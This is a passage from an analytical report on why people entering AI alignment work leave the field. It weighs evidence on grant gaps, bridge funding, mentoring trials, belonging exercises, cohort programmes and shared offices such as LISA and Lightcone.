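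Even this small effect may not be due to the support alone. The foundation did not choose the funded departments at random, and it recruited the comparison departments only after the programme had started. The funded departments also admitted fewer students, with better test scores, and Groen and colleagues think this explains part of the improvement.

The foundation had wanted departments to release money as students met their deadlines, but competition for students pushed many departments to promise several years of funding in advance. Students with these guarantees were less likely to drop out just after the first year and somewhat more likely to drop out later (Ehrenberg, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2006, *The Graduate Education Initiative*). Secure funding apparently kept some students in doctorates that did not suit them, so they spent more years there before leaving. Even students with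 six years of fellowships dropped out in substantial numbers.

Unlike the staff of a lab whose grant has expired, most of these students had some income and were deciding whether to go on. Money makes a large difference to people who can't stay without it, but much less to people who are losing interest.

### How alignment entrants are paid

People entering alignment work face funding decisions far more often than the head of an NIH-funded lab. Someone who does a 12-week fellowship, a six-month extension and a project on a one-year grant needs three funding decisions in under two years. An R01 grant lasts more than twice as long as all three combined. Unsurprisingly, some MATS alumni found short grants too stressful to continue with.

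Alignment funders are much faster than the NIH. BlueDot Impact decides on its career-transition grants in about two weeks, whereas an NIH applicant typically waits eight to 20 months for money. Fast decisions reduce the risk of a funding gap only if people can apply at the right time and have a good chance of success. Fellowships have fixed starting dates, so someone whose extension ends in October and who joins the MATS programme in January still has to cover about three months of living expenses.

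Even a 31-day gap counts as an interruption under the NIH study's definition. Dana, the invented entrant from the first section, had a six-month gap with no renewed grant at the end of it.

The largest funding shock so far was the collapse of FTX in November 2022. The exchange's founder had launched the FTX Future Fund that February, and by September it had promised about $160 million to AI safety and other work on long-term risks. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. Grantees who had already received money worried that the bankruptcy estate might try to recover it. Coefficient Giving invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding.

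The collapse could serve as a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research. Researchers could compare people whose grants had arrived by October 2022 with people who were due to be paid in December, and check how many in each group were doing alignment work three years later. The comparison would be imperfect because some people who had been paid set the money aside in case they had to return it, and some who hadn't been paid received replacement grants.

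There may also have been too few individual grantees to detect an effect the size of the one on NIH trainees. With 100 people in each group and exit rates of 15% and 21%, the margin of error on the six-point difference would be about 11 points, so only a much larger effect would show up clearly.

In 2025 the US government cancelled thousands of research grants partway through and later restored some. These cancellations were more severe than late renewals, and they affected people whose work had been going well. But officials cancelled many of the grants because of their topic or university, so labs that lost money may have differed from those that kept it. Five-year career records like those in the NIH study will not exist until 2030.

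### Bridge money

The finding most likely to carry over to alignment is that people on temporary contracts leave when their only source of money is interrupted, even briefly. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. An NIH postdoc belongs to a university and a lab whose head tries hard to keep them. An independent alignment researcher on a grant has neither, so a gap should do more damage. Independent researchers can often earn high salaries as software engineers, so they may leave sooner but suffer less financially. Many also have no other grant coming, so the gap may be permanent.

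Bridge money pays people between one source of funding and the next. If it costs m dollars a month for k months, and prevents a share e of recipients from leaving, the cost of keeping one more person is

C = mk / e

MATS pays $7,680 a month during extensions, so three months of bridge money at that rate would cost about $23,000 per person. If the effect were 6.1 percentage points, as for NIH trainees, keeping one additional person would cost about $378,000. This is twice the $188,000 that MATS can spend on one fellow's stipend and computing during a year's extension. The two costs would be equal if bridge money prevented about 12 exits per 100 recipients, which is plausible for people with no other income. This estimate also leaves out the value of the research that most recipients would do during the three months.

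It would be cheaper to pay only people who already have a job offer or an approved grant that starts later. These people most resemble the NIH staff, whose labs all eventually got their money. People with neither need help more, but for many of them three months' pay would only postpone leaving.

Deciding on renewals earlier could achieve some of the same benefit at almost no cost. People start looking for other work when they don't know whether their funding will continue, so a funder that decides three months before a grant ends gives them less reason to look. Those it turns down also have three months to find something else.

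### Longer grants and second funders

Longer grants reduce the number of times a gap can occur. Suppose that every renewal succeeds, that 20% of renewals come late, and that each late one pushes out 6.1% of the people affected. Over five years, the length of the grants then makes this difference:

| Length of each grant | Renewals in five years | Chance of at least one gap | Share pushed out by gaps |
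|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 | 87% | 10% |
| 1 year | 4 | 59% | 5% |
| 2.5 years | 1 | 20% | 1% |

Both rates come from NIH labs and are only illustrative for alignment. Most of the gain comes from moving from six months to a year or two, and going longer adds little.

Longer grants also have a drawback that the table omits. Funders use short grants to find out who is good at research, and it is harder to stop paying someone in the second year of a three-year award. The Mellon experience suggests that long guarantees given at the start would keep some unsuitable people for longer. It would make more sense to start with a short grant and then offer one or two years to people who have done well. Most fellowships already start with a short grant, but a six-month extension is rather short for the second stage.

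The NIH results also suggest that a second grant helps, even if it comes from the same funder. Labs with several R01s were protected when one payment was late because their other NIH grants had different end dates. Those grants would not have helped if the NIH had stopped paying everyone, which is closer to what the Future Fund's grantees experienced.

An alignment organisation with two grants from Coefficient Giving that end in different years is therefore well protected against a slow funding decision but hardly protected against a change of strategy. If it had two funders, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing both that year would be 1% if the withdrawals were unrelated. The real chance is probably higher, because alignment funders talk to one another, read the same assessments and may depend on the same rise in technology shares. Individuals can rarely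 arrange two grants for themselves, but an organisation that employs them can do so and then move salaries between grants, as the NIH labs did. This is one reason to pay junior researchers through organisations instead of giving each a separate grant.

Bol and colleagues suggest telling applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came, so that they don't wrongly conclude that applying again is pointless. Nobody has tested whether this works in alignment. A programme could do so by telling a random half of its near-miss applicants and comparing how many in each half apply again.

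## Randomised trials of mentoring

People with mentors tend to do better than people without them, but this doesn't reliably show how much mentoring helps, because determined people are more likely to look for a mentor and mentors prefer to help people who seem likely to succeed.

Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, measured the effect of mentoring at Dare IT, a Polish organisation whose volunteer mentors, all women working in technology, help other women move into the industry. Each mentor named two applicants she was willing to mentor, and a lottery decided which one she mentored. About a year after applying, 52% of the mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 43% of those who had lost the lottery and 19% of the applicants no mentor had named.

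Without a lottery, an evaluator would have had to compare the mentored women with the applicants no mentor had named. That gap has two parts:

52 − 19 = (52 − 43) + (43 − 19)

Mentoring accounts for 9 points of the 33-point gap, and the mentors' choice of applicants accounts for the other 24. These percentages leave out women whose online profiles gave only the year they started a job. With those women included, the figures are 61%, 46% and about 28%, and the mentors' choice still accounts for more than half of the gap. The last figure also covers late applicants to another Dare IT programme.

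*Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence* lacked random assignment, so it matched women in a mentoring programme for STEM majors with similar women outside it, much as Heggeness and colleagues did with NIH applicants. Universities rarely record how much a student wants to stay, so such matching can miss an important difference between the groups.

### Women starting engineering degrees

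Most studies of mentoring are weaker than randomised trials. Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017), in *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences*, complained that many had no proper comparison group. Participants also knew the study was about mentoring, and they and their mentors often chose each other.

Dennehy and Dasgupta recruited 150 women who were about to start studying engineering at a US public university, without telling them that the study involved mentors. They randomly assigned 52 to a female mentor, 51 to a male mentor and 47 to no mentor. The mentors were older students in the same branch of engineering who had received half a day's training. They typically met their mentees four times during the first year, for about an hour each time.

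*Female peer mentors early in college have lasting positive impacts* (Wu, Thiem and Dasgupta, 2022) followed the same women until a year after graduation.

| Outcome | Female mentor | Male mentor | No mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in engineering after one year | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| Had an engineering internship | 82% | 65% | 61% |
| Engineering degree | 79% | 71% | 66% |
| Degree in any STEM subject | 92% | 78% | 81% |

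The first-year result is striking but rests on only about 14 departures, none of them among women with female mentors. By graduation, the groups no longer differed significantly in how many had stayed in engineering, but the gap between women with a female mentor and women with none had not shrunk. It was 11 percentage points after one year and 13 points at graduation. The later gap was not significant because many more women had left by then, and chance can more easily produce a gap of that size when there are more departures.

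Wu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in STEM degrees when they compared women who had female mentors with everyone else. A university deciding whether to offer mentors at all would want to compare them with the women who had no mentor. In that comparison, the women with female mentors had an advantage of 11 percentage points, or about six women, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 13 points.

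Some of the women with female mentors had moved from engineering to computer science, mathematics, chemistry or biology. An engineering department would count these women as lost, but a government that wants more scientists would not.

The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, concluded in 2021 that the first-year trial met its standards without reservations. The rating applies to how the researchers ran the trial, but its sample of 150 people was small.

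Women's confidence in their engineering ability and motivation in their courses fell if they had a male mentor or none, and held steady if they had a female mentor. Women whose confidence and motivation held steady were also more likely to finish a STEM degree. Feeling that they belonged in engineering also mattered in the first year. Grades did not differ between the groups, so mentors do not seem to have kept women in science by helping them pass.

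The evidence that confidence kept women in STEM is weaker than the evidence on degrees. Only the mentors were assigned at random, and deciding to leave may itself make a woman doubt her ability. The researchers also had transcripts for all 150 women, but only a third answered the survey in the third year.

Dennehy and Dasgupta found that male mentors met their mentees as often as female mentors did, and that the women found them equally supportive. The main difference was that women felt somewhat closer and more similar to female mentors. Women with male mentors did not think more about changing subject as the year went on, whereas women without mentors did. Yet 18% of the women with male mentors left engineering, compared with 11% of those without mentors. The difference could be due to chance, but it is another reason not to treat thoughts of leaving as a measure of attrition.

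The programme was also very cheap. Mentors received $100 per mentee, so if the 11-point effect on STEM degrees is right, the university paid them about $900 for each additional STEM graduate, not counting training and administration. If the effect were a tenth as large, the figure would be only about $9,000.

### Women in academic economics

The American Economic Association's CeMENT programme is for people much further into a research career. Female assistant professors of economics attend a two-day workshop, where they discuss their work in small groups with senior economists in the same field. More women applied than the workshops could take, so the organisers chose participants by lottery. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie, Blau and Croson, 2020) found that women who got a place were more likely to stay in academia and to have tenure at a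 highly ranked institution.

Of the trials here, this one followed the people whose work is most like that of alignment researchers, and it measured whether they stayed. But an assistant professor already has a post and several years before her tenure decision, while someone finishing a fellowship may have a few weeks of income left. Some women who were not drawn for the workshop presumably found mentors elsewhere, which would make the workshop look less useful than it was.

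### Changing career into technology

The women in the Dare IT trial were closer to most alignment entrants, because they already had some technical skill and were trying to get a first job in a new field. Mentors met them weekly for four months. After twelve months, 61% of the 151 mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 46% of the 147 in the comparison group. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11.

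About half of the gain came from women who kept looking for a technology job instead of taking another kind of job. In the mentored group, 4% had taken a new job outside technology, compared with 12% of the others. Alignment entrants who apply for a year and then return to ordinary software work leave in much the same way. A mentor who persuades them to keep looking could raise retention, but this would benefit them only if they eventually found an alignment job.

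Mentoring also added about 53 contacts to the women's LinkedIn networks, an increase of 23%. Athey and Palikot think that introductions to employers were the main reason it worked. The benefit varied considerably with the mentor:

| Mentor | Effect if yes | Effect if no |
|---|---|---|
| Has managed people | +26 points | 0 points |
| More than five years in technology | +28 points | +2 points |
| Mentoring for the first time | +16 points | +10 points |

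Managers and people with long careers know more employers, which fits the explanation about introductions. Experience as a mentor seems to have mattered little. But mentors chose their own candidates, and the lottery decided only which of those women got a mentor. Managers tended to choose women who would otherwise have struggled. In the comparison group, 38% of the women picked by managers found technology jobs, against 55% of those picked by other mentors. Some of the managers' apparent advantage may come from their choice of candidates.

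Dare IT also ran a programme without mentors, called Challenges, in which women completed six practical assignments and received expert feedback on them. Places were assigned by a separate lottery. After a year, 38% of the women admitted had technology jobs, compared with 27% of those who were not. The programme cost about $15 a person, or roughly $130 for each additional job. Almost all of the benefit went to women with less than five years' work experience, whereas mentoring helped women with more than five years' experience and had no measurable effect on the rest.

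Many alignment entrants are early in their careers, so they may gain as much from producing a realistic piece of work as from having a mentor, provided employers find the work credible. Before designing its assignments, Dare IT asked managers at twelve technology firms what they wanted to see.

Neither lottery measured how long the women stayed in technology after getting a job, and neither could show whether they took jobs that other applicants would otherwise have got. Displacing other applicants hardly matters in an industry that employed 250,000 people in Poland, but it could matter a great deal in alignment, where entry-level jobs are scarce.

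### Two trials that found no effect on retention

*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* describes a trial with 591 new sales agents at a US call centre. The mentors were experienced colleagues, and each pair was supposed to meet for half an hour a week for four weeks. In some training classes, the researchers randomly chose agents to receive a mentor without asking whether they wanted one. In others, agents could first opt out.

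Mentors made no detectable difference to how many agents stayed. In the classes without a choice, having a mentor lowered the share who stayed for 30 days by an estimated 0.1 percentage points and the share who stayed for 60 days by 0.9 points. The margins of error were about 7 and 22 points, so the 60-day estimate does not rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

An earlier version of the research, *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2021), reported that mentored agents were more likely to stay for their first 30 days. The later analysis covered slightly more mentored agents and found no such effect, which suggests the first result was fragile.

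Mentoring made these call centre agents better at their jobs, raising daily sales revenue by 19% in the classes without a choice, but they didn't stay longer. Women in the engineering trial stayed even though their grades didn't improve. A fellowship therefore can't assume that teaching people more will keep them in the field.

Mentoring had no measurable effect on sales where agents could opt out. The 17% who declined were weaker sellers, and similar agents gained the most when mentoring was mandatory. Presenting mentoring as optional may also have reduced its effect, because pairs in the voluntary classes completed fewer of their meetings. A course that offers mentors only to people who ask may miss those who would benefit most.

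The other discouraging result comes from a trial with new teachers in the United States, reported by IES, the research institute of the US Department of Education. Some teachers received a trained, full-time mentor for one or two years, monthly training sessions and chances to watch experienced teachers. The others received their school's usual support. After three years, the two groups were equally likely to have stayed in their school, their district and the profession.

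This programme was by far the most intensive of the five. However, the comparison group had ordinary school support, so the trial measured the effect of additional mentoring. It doesn't show what would happen to new teachers with no help. An independent alignment researcher working alone on a grant may have much less support than the comparison group did.

### Which features seem to matter

| Trial | Mentor | Contact | Effect on staying or entering |
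|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students | Older student in the same subject | About four hours in a year | +11 points for STEM degrees with a female mentor, −3 with a male one |
| Women economists | Senior economists in the same field | Two-day workshop | More stayed in academia |
| Polish career changers | Experienced woman who chose her mentee | Weekly for four months | +15 points in technology jobs |
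| Call-centre agents | Experienced colleague, assigned at random | Two hours in a month | None found |
| New teachers | Trained full-time mentor | One or two years | None found |

More contact with mentors did not reliably produce better results. The teachers had the most contact, and the engineering students had only a few hours. A study without randomisation would probably still find that people who met their mentors more often did better, because people who are about to leave tend to stop coming to meetings.

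The mentor's sex is the best-supported feature, because only the engineering trial randomly assigned a characteristic of the mentor. Even in that trial, much of the evidence depends on whether a handful of women left or stayed. The mentor's experience and contacts come next, based on the Polish results. Choosing one's own mentee can't be essential, since the engineering mentors did not choose theirs.

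Comparing whole trials is riskier, because they differ in nearly every respect. The three programmes that seemed to work helped people through a transition in a field where they were a minority. The two that didn't improve retention were for people already in ordinary jobs, some of whom may have left because of pay or working hours, which a mentor can't change.

Rosholm (2024), in a meta-analysis of programmes to reduce dropout from higher education, found effects large enough to matter economically. Programmes that adjusted for gender and ability were among the most promising. This fits the engineering result, but the analysis covers dropout prevention in general and does not estimate the effect of mentoring trained adults.

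### How far the results extend beyond women

Every trial with a positive effect on retention or entry enrolled only women. Whether men entering alignment would benefit as much depends on why the mentoring worked. Dennehy and Dasgupta's theory is that successful members of a group protect others in it against stereotypes that they don't belong. Men who enter technical fields rarely face that stereotype, so if this is right, they should gain less. Some other entrants might gain, such as people from countries or professions with few members in the field.

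If mentoring helps mainly through introductions, its effect should depend less on sex than on whom someone already knows. In Poland the estimated effect was 26 points for women in small towns and 3 points for women in Warsaw, although that difference could be due to chance. The people in Australia and New Zealand who rated a lack of mentoring among their biggest obstacles mostly can't meet alignment researchers at lunch, as someone in Berkeley can, so they may be the better group to help first.

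Both explanations could be partly right. The Polish mentors were also women, and no one has tested whether equally well-connected men would have helped the same mentees as much.

### What peers could do in alignment

In the 2024 MATS survey, which fewer than half of alumni answered, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. All of them had mentors, so the survey can't show how many would have left alignment without one.

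Even more respondents, 82%, gave their peers the same rating. But these peers were fellows at the same stage, while the engineering mentors were two or three years ahead of their mentees, so the rating is weak evidence for the kind of peer mentoring tested in the trial.

Alumni found mentors least valuable when the mentors had very little time or little experience of mentoring. The complaint about inexperience seems to conflict with the Polish trial, where first-time mentors did about as well as others, but the job is different. Introducing someone to an employer takes contacts, while supervising a research project also requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and people may get better at that with practice.

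Some of what mentors do should be easy to hand to peers. A fellow who finished a year ago can explain how applications work, read a draft, warn about common mistakes and reassure someone after a rejection. The engineering mentors did much the same, and their mentees' confidence held up. A senior researcher who spends an hour a week with each of three fellows could supervise four or five in the same time if a recent alumnus took over a third of each hour.

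Peers are less likely to be able to replace a senior researcher's recommendation or contacts. Alignment employers rely heavily on the opinion of colleagues they trust, and 39% of MATS respondents wanted job recommendations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that personal connections are the most promising route to a job for generalists, such as operations staff. Recent fellows usually have few connections to offer. Peers also can't be expected to tell a newcomer reliably when a research direction is a dead end, though no trial has tested who is best at this.

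Another risk is that a mentor and mentee who are both recent fellows may apply for the same job. This did not arise in the engineering trial because older students do not compete with first-year students. Programmes could avoid it by choosing peer mentors who already have a post.

MATS could use the Polish design to measure the effect of its own mentors. Kidd doubts that MATS mentors would accept a lottery, but 151 of Dare IT's 160 mentors agreed to one when they could choose both candidates. The other nine declined because they didn't want to assess people they might not get. MATS would need two acceptable candidates for each place, or about 250 for a cohort the size of summer 2026, and far more applicants than that reached mentor review. Its places are more valuable than Dare IT's, so its mentors might be less willing to leave the choice to chance. MATS would also still have to wait for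 the results.

Peer mentoring would be easier to test on people finishing introductory courses, because there are far more of them and senior researchers would not have to spend time on it. BlueDot Impact could offer a peer mentor to a random half of its graduates and check a year later who was working in the field. If 25% normally found such work, the trial would need about 330 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%.

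## Cohort programmes and belonging: does community keep people?

Organisers who want to keep newcomers in a field can try to build community in two ways. One is a short exercise that changes how people interpret early setbacks, such as a lonely first month. The other is a cohort programme, which gives a group shared work and often housing, advice and money. Researchers have tested the exercise in randomised trials, but most evidence on cohort programmes comes from matched comparisons, which are much more vulnerable to selection bias.

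### A half-hour exercise before college

A new student who eats alone for a week may decide that people like them don't belong at the college. If they then avoid classmates and lecturers, they make fewer friends and feel even less at home. The exercise is meant to interrupt this cycle by showing students that such worries are common and usually fade.

The psychologist Gregory Walton and colleagues tested a social-belonging exercise at 22 American colleges in *Where and with whom does a brief social-belonging intervention promote progress* (2023). The main analysis covered 26,911 students who started in 2015 or 2016. The researchers randomly assigned them to either the belonging exercise or a control exercise, which they completed online in the summer before college. In the belonging exercise, students saw survey results about older students' worries, read personal stories about how those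 worries had eased, and wrote an essay on the subject for future students. The exercise took less than 30 minutes, according to Stanford's *Improving student success through social belonging* (2023).

The main outcome was the share of students who completed their first year full-time at the same college. In supportive settings, the exercise raised this share by two percentage points, or one student in 50, among groups that had tended to progress at lower rates. Stanford estimates that if all 749 colleges represented by the sample offered it, about 12,100 more students would complete the year. Those colleges admit over a million new students annually, so the average gain across all of them would be at most 1.2 points.

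Even a gain that small could be worth having, because the exercise is free and quick. But students who complete one year may still leave before graduating. *Evidence for College Students’ Decreasing Sense of Belonging over Time* found that students felt less and less part of their campus in later years, so the effect of a single exercise before the first term may wear off.

### Where the exercise worked

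Walton's team expected the exercise to help only where students had a real chance to make friends and find mentors. To test this, they divided the students into 374 groups by ethnicity, college, year of entry and whether they were the first in their family to attend college. They measured how strongly the control students in each group felt they belonged at the end of the first year, because those students had not done the exercise and it could not have changed their answers.

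Kroeper, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Gets to Belong in College?* that the exercise had no detectable effect on progress in the groups with the lowest scores, roughly the bottom third. Above that level it helped on average. The researchers found the cut-off from the trial's own results, so it might differ in another trial. The measure is also indirect, since students may feel out of place for reasons that have little to do with their college.

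Opportunities to belong varied widely by race and college. About 97% of the groups of white students were above the cut-off, compared with 28% of the groups of Black students, and no college had every group above it. Students tended to feel more at home where more people shared their background (correlation 0.59). But group size did not fully explain the differences, because students from the same background could do well at one college and badly at another.

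Earlier trials had mixed results. What Works Clearinghouse's *Social Belonging Interventions* (2022) identified three sound studies that measured progress in college, and only one found a clear improvement. That study, *A customized belonging intervention improves retention of socially disadvantaged students*, tested an exercise adapted to the campus with 1,063 students at one university. After a year, 86% of disadvantaged students who did the exercise were still enrolled, compared with 76% of those who did not. The 22-college trial is a better guide to what a typical organiser should expect, although adapting the exercise may have helped.

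An alignment course could easily copy the exercise by asking people who now work in the field to describe their early rejections. One rejection from a competitive fellowship is weak evidence of a person's ability, and some people probably give up too soon. But the message has to be true. If a newcomer faces hundreds of competitors for a few beginner jobs, telling them that things usually get better could lead them to waste another year on applications. The college trial did not test this, but its results suggest that encouragement does little for people without real opportunities.

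### The Meyerhoff Scholars Program

The Meyerhoff Scholars Program, which began in 1989 at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, is one of the best-known cohort programmes in American science. It is open to students of any background who care about diversity in science, and about 71% of its members have come from under-represented minorities. Members attend a summer school together before their first term, receive scholarships and close academic advice, and join research labs early.

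In *Replicating Meyerhoff for Inclusive Excellence in STEM*, Sto. Domingo, Sharp and colleagues (2019) report that 84% of the 879 minority students in the Meyerhoff programme's first 26 cohorts stayed in the programme and earned a science or engineering degree. Chen found that only about half of American STEM entrants stayed in STEM. But Meyerhoff staff interview applicants and choose students partly for their interest in a research career, so one would expect those students to do better than average even without the programme.

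Researchers have used two comparison groups to allow for this. The first is students who won a place, turned it down and went to another university. They were half as likely as participants to earn a STEM degree, and about a fifth as likely to pursue or complete a graduate degree in STEM. Both groups had passed the same selection, so the staff's judgement can't explain the gap. The students' decision to decline might explain some of it, because someone unsure about science has good reason to refuse a programme designed to produce scientists. Any differences between the universities they attended would also contribute to the gap.

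The second comparison group comes from the same universities as the programme members. Pennsylvania State University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill copied the Meyerhoff model. Sto. Domingo and colleagues matched members at all three universities with other students of similar ethnicity, sex, academic interests, school grades and test scores. Between 91% and 94% of members stayed in STEM, compared with 78% to 80% of the matched students. The figures for members include everyone who began the summer school, so dropping weaker students could not raise a programme's retention rate.

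The matched students had not gone through the interviews, though, and many may never have wanted to join. A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every well-qualified student is either committed to science, with a 95% chance of staying, or undecided, with a 60% chance. If a share c of a group is committed, its retention is

R = 0.95c + 0.60(1 − c)

Retention of 79% then means that 54% of the matched students were committed, and retention of 92% means that 91% of the members were. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap only if interviews and students' own choices had removed nearly everyone who was undecided, which seems unlikely. Explaining half the gap would require only 73% of members to be committed, which is quite plausible.

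The replications show that the model can work outside the university that invented it. In the first cohorts, 67% of students at North Carolina and 80% at Penn State earned a STEM degree within four years, compared with 31% of the first Meyerhoff cohort, many of whom took longer. The two universities could draw on more than 20 years of Meyerhoff experience. They also copied its way of choosing students, so the replications can't show how much of the success is due to selection.

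### Research courses at Texas

The Freshman Research Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin gives students a shared project without most of the other support. First- and second-year students work in teams in research labs on problems such as programming robots or developing a test for the Zika virus. UT Austin's *Hands-On Science Courses Boost Graduation Rates and STEM Retention* claims that for every ten participants, two graduate who would otherwise have dropped out or taken more than six years, and three more earn STEM degrees.

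Rodenbusch, Hernandez and colleagues (2016), in *Early Engagement in Course-based Research Increases Graduation Rates*, paired 2,449 participants with non-participants who had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that likelihood from test scores, the number of mathematics and science courses taken at school, family income, parents' education and other records, none of which measured how much a student wanted to be a scientist.

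The programme consists of three courses, and the results depended heavily on how many a student completed. Rodenbusch and colleagues reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) in two groups. If o is the odds for a comparison student and r is the odds ratio, the predicted chance of success is

p = or / (1 + or)

For an average comparison student, the odds of earning a STEM degree were about 2.45, and the odds of graduating within six years were about 1.96. The table gives the results as percentages.

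| Courses completed | Odds ratio, STEM degree | Chance of a STEM degree | Odds ratio, graduating | Chance of graduating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | 1 | 71% | 1 | 66% |
| First only | 0.69 | 63% | 0.63 | 55% |
| First two | 1.37 | 77% | 1.07 | 68% |
| All three | 6.08 | 94% | 2.43 | 83% |

The two analyses covered different students, and the one on STEM degrees probably included only graduates, which would explain why 71% is higher than 66%. Only students who completed all three courses differed from the comparison group by more than chance could easily explain. Their graduation rate was 17 points higher, which is close to the university's claim of two extra graduates in ten, so that claim probably doesn't apply to everyone who starts.

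To finish the third course, students had to still be at university and interested in research, a condition the comparison students did not have to meet. Even if the courses had no effect, the keenest students would be more likely to finish, and those who stopped after one course would look worse than average, as they do here. This sorting could explain the whole pattern if, leaving aside students who took two courses, about three-quarters of the rest had stopped after the first. If fewer stopped, the courses may have helped, or the students who joined may have been keener from the start. Comparing everyone who began the first course with their matched partners would remove the sorting, but not any difference in initial enthusiasm.

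Other studies of early research disagree with each other about retention. *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM* also used matching and found that students in research-based introductory courses were more likely to remain in STEM after one year, and that the difference was larger after two. CIC's *Early exposure to undergraduate research positively impacts later academic performance* (2023) describes research in which first-year projects were associated with better fourth-year grades but had no apparent effect on retention or graduation. Bowman and Holmes (2017) warn that studies in this area often don't adequately account for students choosing to do research themselves.

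Asking people about their plans before they start is a partial remedy. *Broadening participation*, a 20-year follow-up of two science training programmes, matched members with non-members who had similar grades, subjects and intentions to become research scientists. Fellowships could ask applicants the same kind of question with almost no effort.

### Nine parts at once

Sto. Domingo and colleagues list nine parts of the Meyerhoff model, including committed senior staff, scholarships, careful selection, the summer school, early research, advising and community service. Penn State and North Carolina deliberately copied or closely adapted all nine. This was sensible for universities that wanted the programme to work, but the evaluations compare only the full combination with ordinary university life. They therefore cannot show how much of the benefit, if any, comes from friendship among members.

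Penn State paid full tuition and housing, while North Carolina paid part. One programme required members to live on campus for all four years, and another for only the first two. Retention was nearly the same at all three universities, which is weak evidence that full scholarships and four years of shared housing are not essential. All three provided some funding and some shared housing, so these may still matter.

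In surveys, Meyerhoff students considered the summer school and community-building essential for everyone, while the value of some other parts depended on the student. But people can't easily tell which part of a programme kept them in science. The Texas courses are not a clean test of community either. *Dancing for Parkinson's*, a pilot study of one neurophysiology course, notes that no one had yet proven whether the Texas programme makes students feel more connected to other people.

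The question matters because the full bundle is expensive. By their fourth year, the programmes at North Carolina and Penn State cost $2.0 million and $2.6 million a year in state and university money alone. If the summer school and a good adviser produced most of the benefit, a university could help far more students for the same amount.

### What MATS alumni say about their peers

Fellowships also combine several kinds of support, so we can't tell from MATS's retention figures how much the peers contributed. In the 2024 alumni survey, though, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value.

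Fewer than half of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni who valued their peers this much could be from 38% to 92%. The question was also about value in general, and a fellow could enjoy the company, learn a lot and still leave the field.

The MATS survey found that 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made no connections of the kinds listed. One alumnus found that "being an independent researcher is incredibly grueling and lonesome" and thought they would probably have been less committed to AI safety without the people they met. Another joined a shared office in London through the programme and made friends at several organisations there. These accounts are some of the most direct testimony that peers keep people in alignment, though they come from people who stayed.

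One alumnus considered MATS among the most important events of their life and "extraordinarily positive on all counts except socially".

### Shared offices and local groups

Many people lose daily contact with colleagues when a fellowship ends, and shared offices are meant to replace it. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 to host small organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. It provides desks, meals, talks and help with immigration, and charges long-term residents according to their circumstances. Its founders argued that strong people were finishing MATS or a doctorate without finding a job, and that researchers are less productive when they work alone.

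Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space* describes a grant of £640,000 over two years. In its launch announcement, LISA said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute had hired some of its residents. It did not say how many residents it had hosted or how many had left the field, so a retention rate can't be calculated from these examples. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one organisation says it met its first full-time research hire in the office. An office can help people find jobs, but it is unknown how many would have found one anyway.

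Local groups mostly serve people at an earlier stage. University groups introduce students to the subject, and one London group runs events for students and young professionals who are new to it. LISA has also hosted an evening for professionals outside the field, with talks and short one-to-one conversations. Attendance at such events is a poor measure of retention because most attendees have not yet entered the field.

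Lightcone, which builds infrastructure for people working on existential risks, ran a shared office in Berkeley from August 2021 until it closed the office in March 2023. About 500 to 600 people used it, including guests. Rent, food, contractors and staff cost roughly $1.4 million a year, enough to give about 60 people three months of bridge funding at MATS's rate.

Ben Pace, who helped run the office, thought that people there had not invested much in one another and that few new projects had begun except between people who already knew each other well. MATS alumni reported many more collaborations. The two accounts may differ because it is easier to meet a collaborator than to start a project with one. Fellows may also collaborate more because they share deadlines and seminars, whereas people in an office mostly do their own work.

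Lightcone's founders closed the office because they had come to doubt that the wider community was doing more good than harm, especially after FTX collapsed. They were not responding to members leaving the field. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other users, and learned of benefits he had not known about. His criticism is informed, but he wrote it while explaining the decision to close the office.

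### When work, housing and friends overlap

A close community can make it easier to ask for help but harder to rest, as one burned-out resident in Berkeley found. Its members can also lose touch with what outsiders find normal. One person who spent the summer of 2026 in a shared office noticed that their idea of a reasonable career had changed, and a colleague had picked up the gestures and speech of the people around him.

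Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and believed they had better ideas after moving away. He did not know whether their work had improved, and he admitted that some of his unhappiness might come from seeing a community he liked become more professional. His account is still a reason not to assume that more contact always helps.

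The office created a new boundary between insiders and outsiders. Habryka felt strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He gave in, and later considered this a serious mistake. Even he worried about being left out of important groups.

This may be a particular problem for people who join in mid-career. A 40-year-old lawyer at an event where most people are in their twenties, share houses and use the same jargon may find it exciting, or may wonder whether it is a bit like a cult. Mid-career entrants also know what competent management looks like and may notice sooner when it is missing. In the college trial, students tended to feel they belonged where more people shared their background. If the same applies here, a few experienced colleagues might help a mid-career entrant more than another social event.

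Offices outside the main hub could reduce some of these drawbacks. LISA's founders pointed out that many capable people in London would not or could not move to the San Francisco Bay Area because of visas, partners, family or culture. Someone who joins a local office can keep their home and friends, so they give up less to try the field and have more to return to if it doesn't suit them.

### Ties that keep the wrong people

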